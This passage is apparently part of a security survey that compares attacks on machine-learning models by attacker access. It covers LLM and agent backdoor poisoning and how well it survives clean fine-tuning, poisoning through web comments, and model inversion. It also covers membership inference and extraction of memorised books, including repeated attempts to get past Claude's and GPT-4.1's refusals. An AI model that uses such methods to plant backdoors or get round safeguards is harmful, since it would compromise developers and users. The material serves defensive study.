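- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut an agent backdoor's success from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning did not reduce it further.
- In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a reasoning model went from 81% to 80% after clean fine-tuning. On a smaller model, preference training reduced it from 60% to 51%.
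- *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested distillation, in which a new model learns from an old one's answers. With clean inputs, ordinary backdoors almost disappeared, but one tied to a pattern already present in clean images carried over.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with the name Michael in every request. A model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests included other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael.

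Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists helped the model link German to the name rather than the task. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always appear together, so either could be the cue for German. The clean lists include the task without German, which rules out the task as the cue. The effect was strongest when clean and poisoned examples were closely matched, and it still required a minimum number of poisoned ones. A developer who tests a supplier's dataset by itself could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing that dataset with similar clean data.

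### From a comment to a training set

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data. A real attacker has to get text past web crawlers and filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for public comments, using crawled pages and an open filtering system and posting nothing on real sites:

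0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Together, these rates give a success rate of roughly 0.13% per page, so getting 250 documents through would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

That range is too high in that it includes pages that have no comments. An attacker who used only pages with comments would need about 6,300 pages, if every site published the comment. It is also too low, because the simulated comments averaged only 37.5 words, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

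Graf and colleagues also tested whether comment-like text could make models favour one company over another. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their largest model's preference for the attacker's choice rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning reduced it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. The effect shrank more in larger models than in smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for agent backdoors.

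Developers can reduce the risk by removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that anyone can edit, or comparing copies of a page from different dates. Some also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

### Organised attempts in 2026

Poison Fountain, an open attempt by opponents of AI to poison models, began in January 2026. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to an endless supply of faulty code. A member told *The Register* that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. Landymore (2026) notes in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that nobody yet knew how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter out the code.

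The project aims to do general damage, so the share of the training data that is poisoned matters. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of them takes 10 billion tokens, or 10 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, and all of those pages have to get through the developer's filtering.

The Reddit group r/poison, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was a claim in a DuckDuckGo search summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies. No one appears to have published a measurement of damage to a trained model from either campaign.

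The DuckDuckGo summary is poor evidence of such damage, because AI search tools base their answers on web pages they fetch when someone asks a question. A false page can therefore change the answer without changing the model's parameters. The same probably applies to Google's AI Overviews, which in February described a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, uses that example to show how easily people can manipulate these systems, but doubts that doing so is effective protest.

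Some researchers also use "poisoning" for planting false pages that a system retrieves at the time of use, as in indirect prompt injection. The attacker can see the result quickly, and the operator can fix it by removing the page. The amount of clean text matters because the false page has to outrank the others. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages reached the top ten search results for 86.4% of queries in a collection of 100,000 passages and 74.2% in one of 21 million.

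### Signed data and rollback

Raff and colleagues call black-box and grey-box poisoning "unrealistic" unless the company is negligent. The signatures they recommend protect stored data, but a web page poisoned before the developer collected it will still get a valid signature.

They think poisoning at the source is harder because the attacker would have to alter an image so that it poisons the model even when labelled correctly, or get hired as a labeller and avoid detection. That argument applies to classifiers trained on labelled images. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, so the correct answers come from the text itself and no labeller checks them.

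Rolling back to older data would have worked for developers who kept the original pictures from an image list, and hashes serve much the same purpose. Rollback works less well against a Wikipedia snapshot that already contains the malicious edit. It also requires the developer to know that an attack happened, and roughly when. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning. Even after discovering it, a developer might have to retrain the model from scratch.

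For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend controls on what the model can do, such as isolating it from the rest of the computer and asking a person to approve risky commands. These controls work even if the developer never finds the poison.

The "unrealistic" verdict therefore seems to understate attackers' access to training data. Practitioners often train on public data, and doing so is hardly negligent. But the near-zero attack rate in the nine-cell table may still be right, since there is no confirmed case of a criminal using a backdoor planted through public web data, possibly because the attack is rarely profitable.

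### Who would gain

Saboteurs, and perhaps competitors, could benefit from making a model write gibberish, but thieves would not. Advertisers and propagandists would benefit from a lasting change in a model's preferences, but this effect faded the most after fine-tuning. Criminals and hostile states would benefit from making an agent run their program, but this seems to require far more poisoned data.

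The attacker also has to wait until a developer collects the data, trains a model and releases it. If the model is public, the attacker can then enter the trigger to test whether the backdoor works. If the response is normal, the attacker can't tell whether a filter removed the poison, later training erased it or the developer never collected it. Repeated tests could also expose the trigger to the developer. With a private model, the attacker may learn nothing until the backdoor contacts their server, which would also give investigators an address to block.

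Suppose, using invented percentages, that the poison has a 50% chance of entering the training data, the backdoor then has a 10% chance of surviving, and there is a 20% chance that it reaches a victim worth attacking. The overall chance of success is 1%, so a campaign that costs $5,000 is profitable on average only if a success brings in more than $500,000, even before counting the cost of being caught. A criminal might therefore prefer an evasion attack, which could cost two cents in queries and have an immediate result.

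An attacker who has the model's parameters avoids much of this uncertainty, because they can plant the backdoor and test it before anyone else uses the model. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). She changed her own copy, so a criminal using this method would still have to persuade victims to download the poisoned copy.

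The table combines these results with those for targeted poisoning. The success rates come from different tests and apply only if the poison has reached the training data.

| Attacker and goal | Success | Resources | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, one chosen error | 85–100% on two image datasets with the best method | The victim's feature extractor and 25 to 250 poisoned images | Good if the extractor is public and the attacker can add images |
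| White-box, backdoor in a downloadable model | 100% at first, 40–49% after clean fine-tuning | As little as $100 and an hour, plus a way to get victims to use the copy | High if many people download it |
| Grey-box, one chosen error | 45% with the right architecture, 8–25% with the wrong one | A surrogate and 500 of 50,000 training images | Low, because the attacker usually gets one attempt |
| Black-box, one chosen error, unknown extractor | About 10% | A surrogate and 25 to 250 poisoned images | Low |
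| Black-box, chosen errors through a public image list | 60% to over 90% | 1,000 pictures on web addresses costing up to $1,000 | Moderate, but depends on who downloads the list and when |
| Black-box, gibberish after a trigger | Worked at all four model sizes, but later training can remove it | 250 documents | Little except for a saboteur |
| Black-box, agent backdoor | 10.5–92.7% of prompts within 32 tries, depending on the trigger | About 500,000 documents | Potentially very high, but slow and hard to confirm |
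| Black-box, general damage | No measured effect from the 2026 campaigns | A share of all training data, so the amount grows with the dataset | No direct profit |

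## Model inversion from parameters, scores or labels

Poisoning changes what a model learns, whereas reconstruction, or model inversion in the narrow sense, tries to recover what it has already learned. The attacker picks a class y, such as one person in a face-recognition model, and searches for the input x that fits it best:

maximise log P(y | x) over x, where x has to be a plausible input

Here P(y | x) is the model's confidence that x belongs to class y. The calculation resembles evasion, except that the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an existing image. The search can therefore produce an unrecognizable image, because neural networks also assign high confidence to some of these. Much of the research tries to restrict the search to realistic inputs.

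### Survey answers and faces in 2015

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) compared white-box and black-box attackers on two kinds of model. The first was the decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions. BigML, a marketplace for models, offered trees built from two surveys, one asking whether people had cheated on a partner and the other whether they had watched a pornographic film in the past year.

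The attacker knew most of a person's other answers and tested which answer to the sensitive question best fitted those answers. This took the black-box attacker two to four queries. The white-box attacker could also see how many respondents had followed each path through the tree.

| Sensitive question | Attacker | Guesses of "yes" that were right | True "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | White-box | 100% | 21.1% |
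| Cheating | Black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Pornography | White-box | 100% | 0.7% |
| Pornography | Black-box | 38.8% | 1.0% |

The cheating survey had 332 usable responses, about 57 of them from people who admitted cheating. Both attackers correctly identified about 12 of these people. The black-box attacker also wrongly accused two others, so white-box access to the decision tree made the accusations more reliable but did not identify more cheaters.

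For faces, the researchers trained three neural networks on black-and-white photographs of 40 people. The white-box attack started from a blank image and adjusted it by following the gradient. It took 1.4 seconds on the simplest network and between 11 and 22 minutes on the other two. Given a reconstruction from the simplest network and five photographs, crowd workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time.

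The black-box attacker had to estimate each gradient from scores. With 10,304 pixels, one estimate took about 20,600 queries, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds per query. The attack still finished in about a minute on the simplest network and produced images that looked the same as the white-box ones. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days on the other two networks.

They also found that rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the face reconstructed by the black-box attack unrecognisable, and suggested rounding as a simple defence. This defence is much less convincing now, because later attacks don't need scores.

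### Searching a generator

Changing pixels one by one produced poor results on larger networks. In *The Secret Revealer* (2019), Zhang, Jia and colleagues restricted the search to realistic images by using a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The attacker trains it on public photographs of other people, alongside a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. The attacker then searches for the best z instead of the best pixels:

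minimise −log P(y | G(z)) + λ × L_prior(z)

G(z) is the generated face. The identity loss, the first term, is low when the target model recognises the face as the chosen person. The realism loss, the second term, is high when the face looks unlike the public photographs. λ sets the balance between the two losses. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient through both the model and the generator.

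Later white-box attacks also use the target model to train the generator. KED-MI trains the second network to predict the target model's answers, and looks for a group of suitable faces rather than one. PLG-MI uses the target model to label the public photographs, then trains a generator that can produce faces for a chosen label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) used a related method on chest X-rays in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*.

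### Replacing the gradient

An attacker who sees only scores can search for z by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2023) trained an agent, another small network, to propose values of z. The agent's reward rises with the target person's score and falls when someone else's score comes close. Their attack, RLB-MI, trains a separate agent for each person, with 40,000 attempts per agent. *PPO-MI* (2025) uses the same approach with a different learning algorithm.

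Label-only evasion follows the boundary between classes. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, instead looked for a point far from that boundary, on the theory that such a face is more typical of the person. Their attack, BREP-MI, works like this:

1. Generate random faces until the model gives one the target's label.
2. Query 32 points at a fixed distance around that z.
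3. If some points get the wrong label, move away from their average position.
4. If all 32 get the right label, increase the distance by 30% and repeat.

The attack stops when it can't fit a larger sphere inside the class.

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, used labels to build a surrogate. In their attack, LOKT, a generator produces faces, the target model labels them, and the attacker trains classifiers on these labelled faces. The attacker then runs PLG-MI on the classifiers, whose parameters the attacker knows. Having the target label public photographs instead worked much worse (6% success against 42% in a test with one surrogate), because few of the photographs resembled some of the people in the private data.

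### The three levels on one model

All three teams attacked a standard image network, VGG16, trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The generators were trained on CelebA photographs of other people. The table gives the share of reconstructions that a second classifier recognised as the right person.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Kahla and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
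|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Revealer* | Parameters | 15% | 19% | 18% |
| KED-MI | Parameters | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| PLG-MI | Parameters | – | – | 97% |
| MIRROR | Scores | – | 41% | – |
| RLB-MI | Scores | – | 66% | – |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 63% | 58% | 57% |
| LOKT, three surrogates | Labels | – | – | 87% |

The settings differ slightly. For example, Han and colleagues trained their own target model, and KED-MI and PLG-MI use their own generators. BREP-MI's result varies by six points between papers, so gaps of that size mean little.

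In much of this table, the method matters more than the level of access. MIRROR, an earlier attack that searches with a genetic algorithm, did worse with scores than BREP-MI did with labels. On two other networks, RLB-MI beat KED-MI by 80% to 77% and 79% to 74%. As in the poisoning tests, the better-informed attacker could have used the same method, so these results only show that KED-MI made poor use of the parameters. The fairest estimate of how much the parameters help is the 10-point difference between PLG-MI and LOKT, because LOKT runs PLG-MI on a surrogate.

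Less access also costs more queries. At $1 per 1,000, the typical price in the evasion tests, the attacks would cost:

| Attack | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | None | Nothing |
| RLB-MI | At least 40,000 per person | $40 or more per person |
| BREP-MI | 10,000–16,000 per person, or about 60,000 | $10–60 per person |
| LOKT | 12.7 million in total | $12,700, or $42 per person for 300 people |

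Kahla and colleagues reported the lower range for BREP-MI. Nguyen and colleagues reported the higher figure, about 18 million queries for 300 people, which includes the search for starting faces. LOKT's total doesn't depend on how many people the attacker targets, because the surrogates cover all 1,000. It is therefore a bad choice for recovering one face but the cheapest way to recover all of them, at about $13 each.

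Time and query limits may be bigger obstacles. At half a second per query, 60,000 queries take about eight hours and 12.7 million take 73 days, unless the attacker runs many at once. Few of the practitioners surveyed in 2023 allowed even 40,000 queries.

These attacks need little computing compared with training a large model. Every attack in the table needs a generator, and Han and colleagues trained theirs on 30,000 small images. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the white-box search took 600 to 2,400 steps per reconstruction. RLB-MI has to train a new agent for each person, while LOKT trains its surrogates once.

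### Public photographs as knowledge

Papers call RLB-MI black-box and BREP-MI label-only, but in both attacks the attacker knows that the model recognises faces and has thousands of photographs similar to the private ones. By Wen and colleagues' definition, the photographs alone make the attacker grey-box.

To see how much this helps, researchers replaced the CelebA photographs with FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Nguyen and colleagues give these results for a face-recognition network called FaceNet64, still trained on CelebA:

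| Attack | What the attacker sees | Generator trained on CelebA | Generator trained on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | Parameters | 99% | 95% |
| KED-MI | Parameters | 81% | 54% |
| LOKT, three surrogates | Labels | 94% | 62% |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 74% | 43% |

RLB-MI fell from 79% to 43% in a similar test by Han and colleagues. Losing the well-matched photographs weakened most of these attacks more than losing the parameters would.

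The variety of the public data matters as well as its similarity to the private data. When the private data came from PubFig83, a much smaller collection, training the generator on FFHQ instead of the public part of PubFig83 raised BREP-MI's success rate from 66% to 80%. That public part contained only 33 people, too few for a generator to learn how faces vary.

White-box attacks can also depend on data that is hard to obtain. *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the dataset requirements of some of them unrealistic. Images of faces are easy to find on the web, but someone attacking a model trained on a company's confidential engineering drawings might find nothing suitable to train a generator on.

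### How many reconstructions look like the person

The success rates above were all measured with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model. An attack counts as a success if this classifier gives the reconstruction the right name. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that this test is badly flawed. As in an evasion attack, the search may find an image that fools the target model without resembling the person, and such images often also fool another model trained on the same data for the same task.

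They checked this with reconstructions that did not look like the intended person. The second classifier still accepted 89% of them in one setup and 98% in another. When they gave ordinary photographs of other people random names from the private data, it accepted less than 1%. The reconstructions therefore contained something that the classifiers responded to but a viewer would not recognise as the person.

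To replace the old test, Ho and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction with four real photographs and asked whether they showed the same person. They rescored 27 combinations of attack, defence, model and dataset this way, and no attack succeeded much more than 80% of the time. For undefended models, the old test had accepted between 41% and 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected.

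These are the results for VGG16 and CelebA:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | Parameters | 73% | 70% |
| PLG-MI | Parameters | 99% | 74% |
| LOMMA | Parameters | 90% | 80% |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 81% | 73% |

Out of 100 PLG-MI reconstructions, about 74 resembled the person and 26 did not, but the second classifier accepted almost all of them, so its 99% score is a poor measure of the attack's success. After rescoring, PLG-MI's lead over the label-only attack, BREP-MI, shrinks from 18 points to one, and the best white-box attack, LOMMA, leads BREP-MI by seven. If an attack brings in $10,000, as in the earlier example, those seven points would make the parameters worth $700 plus the price of the queries they save. Ho and colleagues did not rescore RLB-MI or LOKT, so the comparison has no score-only result. BREP-MI's 81% on the old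 test is well above the 57% to 63% in the other papers, which suggests that this setup was easier for it.

The choice of public photographs matters even more under the new scoring. When FFHQ replaced CelebA, PLG-MI's success rate on VGG16 fell from 74% to 48%, compared with a fall from 99% to 89% under the old test. In an extreme case, a white-box attacker had only MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art. The attack's success rate was 73% when scored with the second classifier and 1.6% when scored with Gemini.

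Gemini makes mistakes too. It accepted 23% of the reconstructions that human viewers had rejected, so the new rates may still be too high. The second classifier accepted 44% of the images that people judged to be failures, which is a serious error rate but much lower than most of those Ho and colleagues found with Gemini as the judge. The old rates are clearly inflated, but the estimate of how much depends on whether people or Gemini judge the images. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, recommends combining several measures because no single one can establish that an attack has worked.

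### Defences

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides defences into those that change the training, those that obscure the model's answers and those that mainly look for suspicious queries. An attacker who has copied the parameters can run the model privately and avoid the last two, so only changes to the model itself help against white-box reconstruction.

Ho and colleagues rescored four such changes on a network trained to recognise people from FaceScrub, another set of celebrity photographs:

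| Defence | Model's accuracy | Attack success, second classifier | Attack success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 85% | 29% |
| Train only the later layers on private data | 92.5% | 34% | 25% |
| Remove some shortcuts between layers | 93.0% | 43% | 19% |
| Train with the shortcuts, then remove them | 94.2% | 43% | 18% |
| Adjust the training labels | 92.2% | 17% | 11% |

The first defence lowered the attacks' success by less than four points when Gemini was used as the evaluator, although it had seemed to prevent most of them. It had mainly stopped the misleading images from transferring to the second classifier. The other defences did help. They lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, which roughly fits the "low" loss that the nine-cell table gives for black- and grey-box inversion.

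*Confidently Wrong* (2026) finds that several defences have the side effect of making models more confident about unfamiliar images. Within each defence, the more confident the model was about these images, the less often reconstruction succeeded, with a correlation of −0.90 or stronger. False confidence may lead the attacker's search towards images that score well but reveal little. But this confidence is undesirable in a face-recognition system, which should be unsure about strangers. The paper proposes a defence that needs fewer resources and resists reconstruction without making the model more confident about unfamiliar images.

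Whether a defence works can depend on the attacker's method. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that PLG-MI got no usable gradient from palmprint classifiers whose numbers had been rounded to eight bits to save computing. That blocks one white-box attack, but an attacker could switch to a method that needs only scores. *Robust Privacy* (2026) hides the small changes in a model's answers that score-only and label-only attacks rely on, but this would do little against someone who can run the model without the protection. The title of *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) suggests that a company may have to choose between protection from reconstruction and protection from evasion.

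Privacy also conflicts with accuracy at a more basic level. *The Secret Revealer* proves that a model's vulnerability to inversion rises with its predictive power, because both depend on a strong link between a person's features and their name. It also reports that standard differential privacy does little against this attack. This is probably because standard differential privacy limits the influence of each photograph, while the attack recovers what about 30 photographs of the same person have in common.

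### What the attacker gains

A reconstructed face shows only what the person typically looks like, not where or when the original photographs were taken, and details such as the hair or background may come from the generator. An actual training record could reveal the place, the time and the real details, or contain a diagnosis or a private message.

The value of a typical example also depends on what the classes are. If each class is a person, the example can identify someone. If the class is "pneumonia", the result is an X-ray that belongs to no particular patient and is about as useful as one in a medical textbook. The survey attack by Fredrikson and colleagues is more harmful because it reveals how a named person answered a sensitive question.

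Even with faces, the attacker usually starts with a name, and a web search for that name may turn up a real photograph for free. Spending $60 on queries makes sense only for people whose faces are hard to find, such as undercover police officers. The attacker would then have no photograph to check the result against. Kahla and colleagues found that searching for too long made the reconstructions worse, and that an attacker had no way to tell when best to stop.

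Face-recognition systems often store a template, a list of numbers that describes a person's face. *LBFTI* (2026) describes an attack that turns a stolen template into a picture meant to pass the system's identity check, which could give the attacker access to that person's account. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, but must be able to submit faces and read their templates, which contain far more information than a label. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes a related method that reconstructs a face from 99 similarity scores, compared with tens of thousands of queries for RLB-MI or BREP-MI.

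An impostor's picture doesn't have to look like the victim unless a person also checks it. Some of the reconstructions that Ho and colleagues count as failures might be good enough, because a second model accepted them as the right person. The attacker would still have to get the picture past any check for a live face, as the criminals in the Chinese tax fraud did with their videos.

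## Membership, memorised text and differential privacy

Membership inference and text extraction target actual training records, unlike face reconstruction. Text extraction recovers passages word for word. Differential privacy is the main defence against both, and the main reason Raff and colleagues call black-box and grey-box inversion "solvable".

### Do parameters help with membership inference?

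Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, define membership inference as calculating a probability:

P(m = 1 | w, z)

Here w is the set of model parameters and z is the record. The value of m is 1 if the record was in the training data and 0 if it was not. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the best possible attack needs only the model's loss on the record, ℓ(w, z). The attacker compares this with τ, the typical loss of models that never saw the record:

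score = (τ − ℓ(w, z)) / T

T measures the randomness in training. A positive score makes membership more likely. The comparison with τ matters because some records are easy to classify. Any spam filter will have a low loss on an email full of the word "prize", whether or not it trained on that email.

For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of its confidence in the correct label. Suppose T is 1, models that never saw a patient's record give its correct label 20% confidence on average, and the target model gives it 90%. The odds of membership then rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. An attacker who was 50% sure that the record was in the training data is now 82% sure, but one who was 1% sure is now only 4% sure.

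The parameters affect the score only through the loss, so an attacker who can see the loss gains nothing from also seeing the parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks can be as good as white-box ones. But their black-box attacker sees the model's confidence in the correct label. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, call such an attacker grey-box and reserve "black-box" for one who sees only the predicted label.

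The proof also depends on an assumption about how training ends:

P(w | training data) ∝ exp(−(1/T) × Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ))

This means that any two sets of parameters with the same total loss are equally likely. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reply in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that ordinary training doesn't work this way. The formula applies to a method that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Most developers use stochastic gradient descent, which takes a limited number of larger steps, each based on a small random batch of examples. The final parameters it reaches depend on the shape of the loss around them as well as on the loss itself.

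Their formula for the best attack therefore has two other important terms, which measure how far the record would move the parameters and whether it would move them in the same direction as the rest of the training data. An attacker needs the parameters to calculate either term.

Suri and colleagues tested a white-box attack based on this formula alongside LiRA, a leading attack that uses only the model's scores and compares them with those of 127 reference models. The table shows the share of training records that each attack identified when it misclassified one in 1,000 non-members as members.

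| Data | LiRA | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The white-box attack did much better on shopping records, but its results on images were mixed. Even the 7.52% true-positive rate may not be much use to an attacker. Among 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data, the attack would correctly identify about 75 members and wrongly flag 99 non-members. LiRA would correctly identify about 10 members and wrongly flag the same number of non-members.

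The comparison also favours the white-box attacker, who knew every other record in the training data. The attack performed much worse without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues gave a loss-based attack the same knowledge on a smaller set of shopping records. It ranked a random member above a random non-member 73.7% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the white-box attack. LiRA reached 76.7% without that knowledge, so access to the parameters gave only a small advantage over the best attack that did not use them.

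The networks in the main tests had at most 32 hidden units, because the exact calculation, like the exact method for poisoning, is impractical for large networks. Suri and colleagues recommend their method for auditing models and don't present it as a better attack. They disprove the claim that knowing a model's parameters never helps an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) repeats the practical claim that attackers can do nearly as well without the parameters, which Suri and colleagues don't disprove.

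### Poisoning as a substitute for parameters

Property inference estimates a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of records that belong to women. For example, several companies might pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one of them might use the filter to learn how negative its competitors' emails are. Chase and colleagues showed that an attacker who contributes some of the data can infer such facts from the model's predicted labels alone.

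The attacker adds records that all have the property and all carry the same label. If few of the other records have the property, the added ones outweigh them and change the model's answers to borderline cases. Take a model that predicts whether people have high incomes. The attacker wants to know whether 10% or 25% of the people in the data are Black, and supplies 10% of the records, all of them Black people labelled as high earners. Consider a Black person who would have a 20% chance of a high income according to the clean data. With the added records, that chance becomes:

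- 62% if 10% of the clean data is about Black people, so an accurate model predicts a high income.
- 45% if 25% of the clean data is about Black people, so it predicts a low one.

The attacker can therefore tell from the label which share is right. Real models are less exact, so the attacker asks the model about 1,000 borderline cases and trains surrogate models to learn how to interpret the answers.

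Chase and colleagues compared this with an earlier white-box attack on models trained on 1,000 census records. Each attack had to choose between two possible shares, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Property | White-box, no poison | Labels only, no poison | Labels only, 3–5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (40% or 60% women) | 96% | 61% | 99% |
| Race (10% or 25% Black) | 95% | 55% | 97% |
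| Random feature (5% or 15%) | 52% | 50% | 100% |

With 30 to 50 poisoned records, the attacker who saw only labels did better than the one who had the parameters. A white-box attacker could poison the data too, but the experiment shows how much an attacker can gain from controlling the data. The nine-cell table doesn't show this because it puts poisoning and inversion in separate rows.

The attacker needs similar data to train the surrogates and apparently has to know the model's architecture. Accuracy fell to 81% against a network with five hidden layers, but recovered to 92% when the training set was ten times larger and the attacker used more surrogates.

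### Memorised text in open-weight models

Language models memorise some of the passages they train on. In the usual test, researchers give a model 50 tokens of a known text and check whether it continues with the next 50. The chance that it does so is the product of the chances of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each token in a 50-token passage had a 90% chance, the probability p of the whole passage would be 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. A model that gives a distinctive passage of this length a probability above 0.5% has almost certainly memorised it.

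Anyone who has a model's parameters can calculate p exactly by running the model once over the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models, which took 394 days of GPU time. They counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained and found nothing extractable except copyright notices and famous quotations.

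Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with a p of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, coverage was under 0.4%. Across the collection that the 200 books came from, only about 0.6% of passages were extractable from this model, so an average is a poor guide to any particular book.

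An attacker who copied this test would need half the book as prompts. But Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter* from a few words of its first line. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the result scored 0.992.

### Memorised text in commercial models

An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities has to request many outputs. If each output has a 1% chance of containing a given passage, the attacker needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the chance is 0.1%, that rises to about 3,000. The attacker also has to recognise the genuine passage among the other outputs.

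The gap is wider when measuring the risk of near-copies, which can be as harmful as exact ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the model had a 14% chance of producing the exact passage, but a 36% chance of producing either that passage or one of two close variants. Reliably estimating a risk of 0.1% can take about 100,000 outputs per passage. A method that uses the model's probabilities gives a minimum for the risk with roughly the computation needed to generate 20 outputs.

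An attacker can often extract text from popular books without seeing the model's probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. The table shows their best result for *Harry Potter*, counting only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words.

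| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest stretch | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied directly. The researchers needed 258 attempts to get past Claude's refusals and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's, and GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter. They used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models. *Harry Potter* is also an unusually easy target, and most of their other runs recovered 10% of the book or less. Grok produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, in a run that cost $42.

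Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its parameters, which gives them limited control over it and a level of access between black-box and white-box. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They then gave the models summaries of other books, without any of the original wording, and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, they reproduced very little, so they had probably memorised the books during their original training.

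The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, counting any match of five words or more. In the tests on unrelated authors, average coverage was 48.5%, and more than three quarters of that came from matches of five to nine words. Stretches of over 50 words made up 5.6% of the coverage, or roughly 3% of the average book. The share was much higher for a few books, and GPT-4o produced 69% of *Coraline* in these longer stretches. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) calls it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more memorised text in leading models.

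### What extracted text is worth

A pirate has no reason to spend $120 on an imperfect copy of a novel that sells for a few dollars, and Cooper and colleagues point out that there are easier ways to pirate books. Copyright owners may gain more from extraction, because extracted text is evidence of copying and US courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work.

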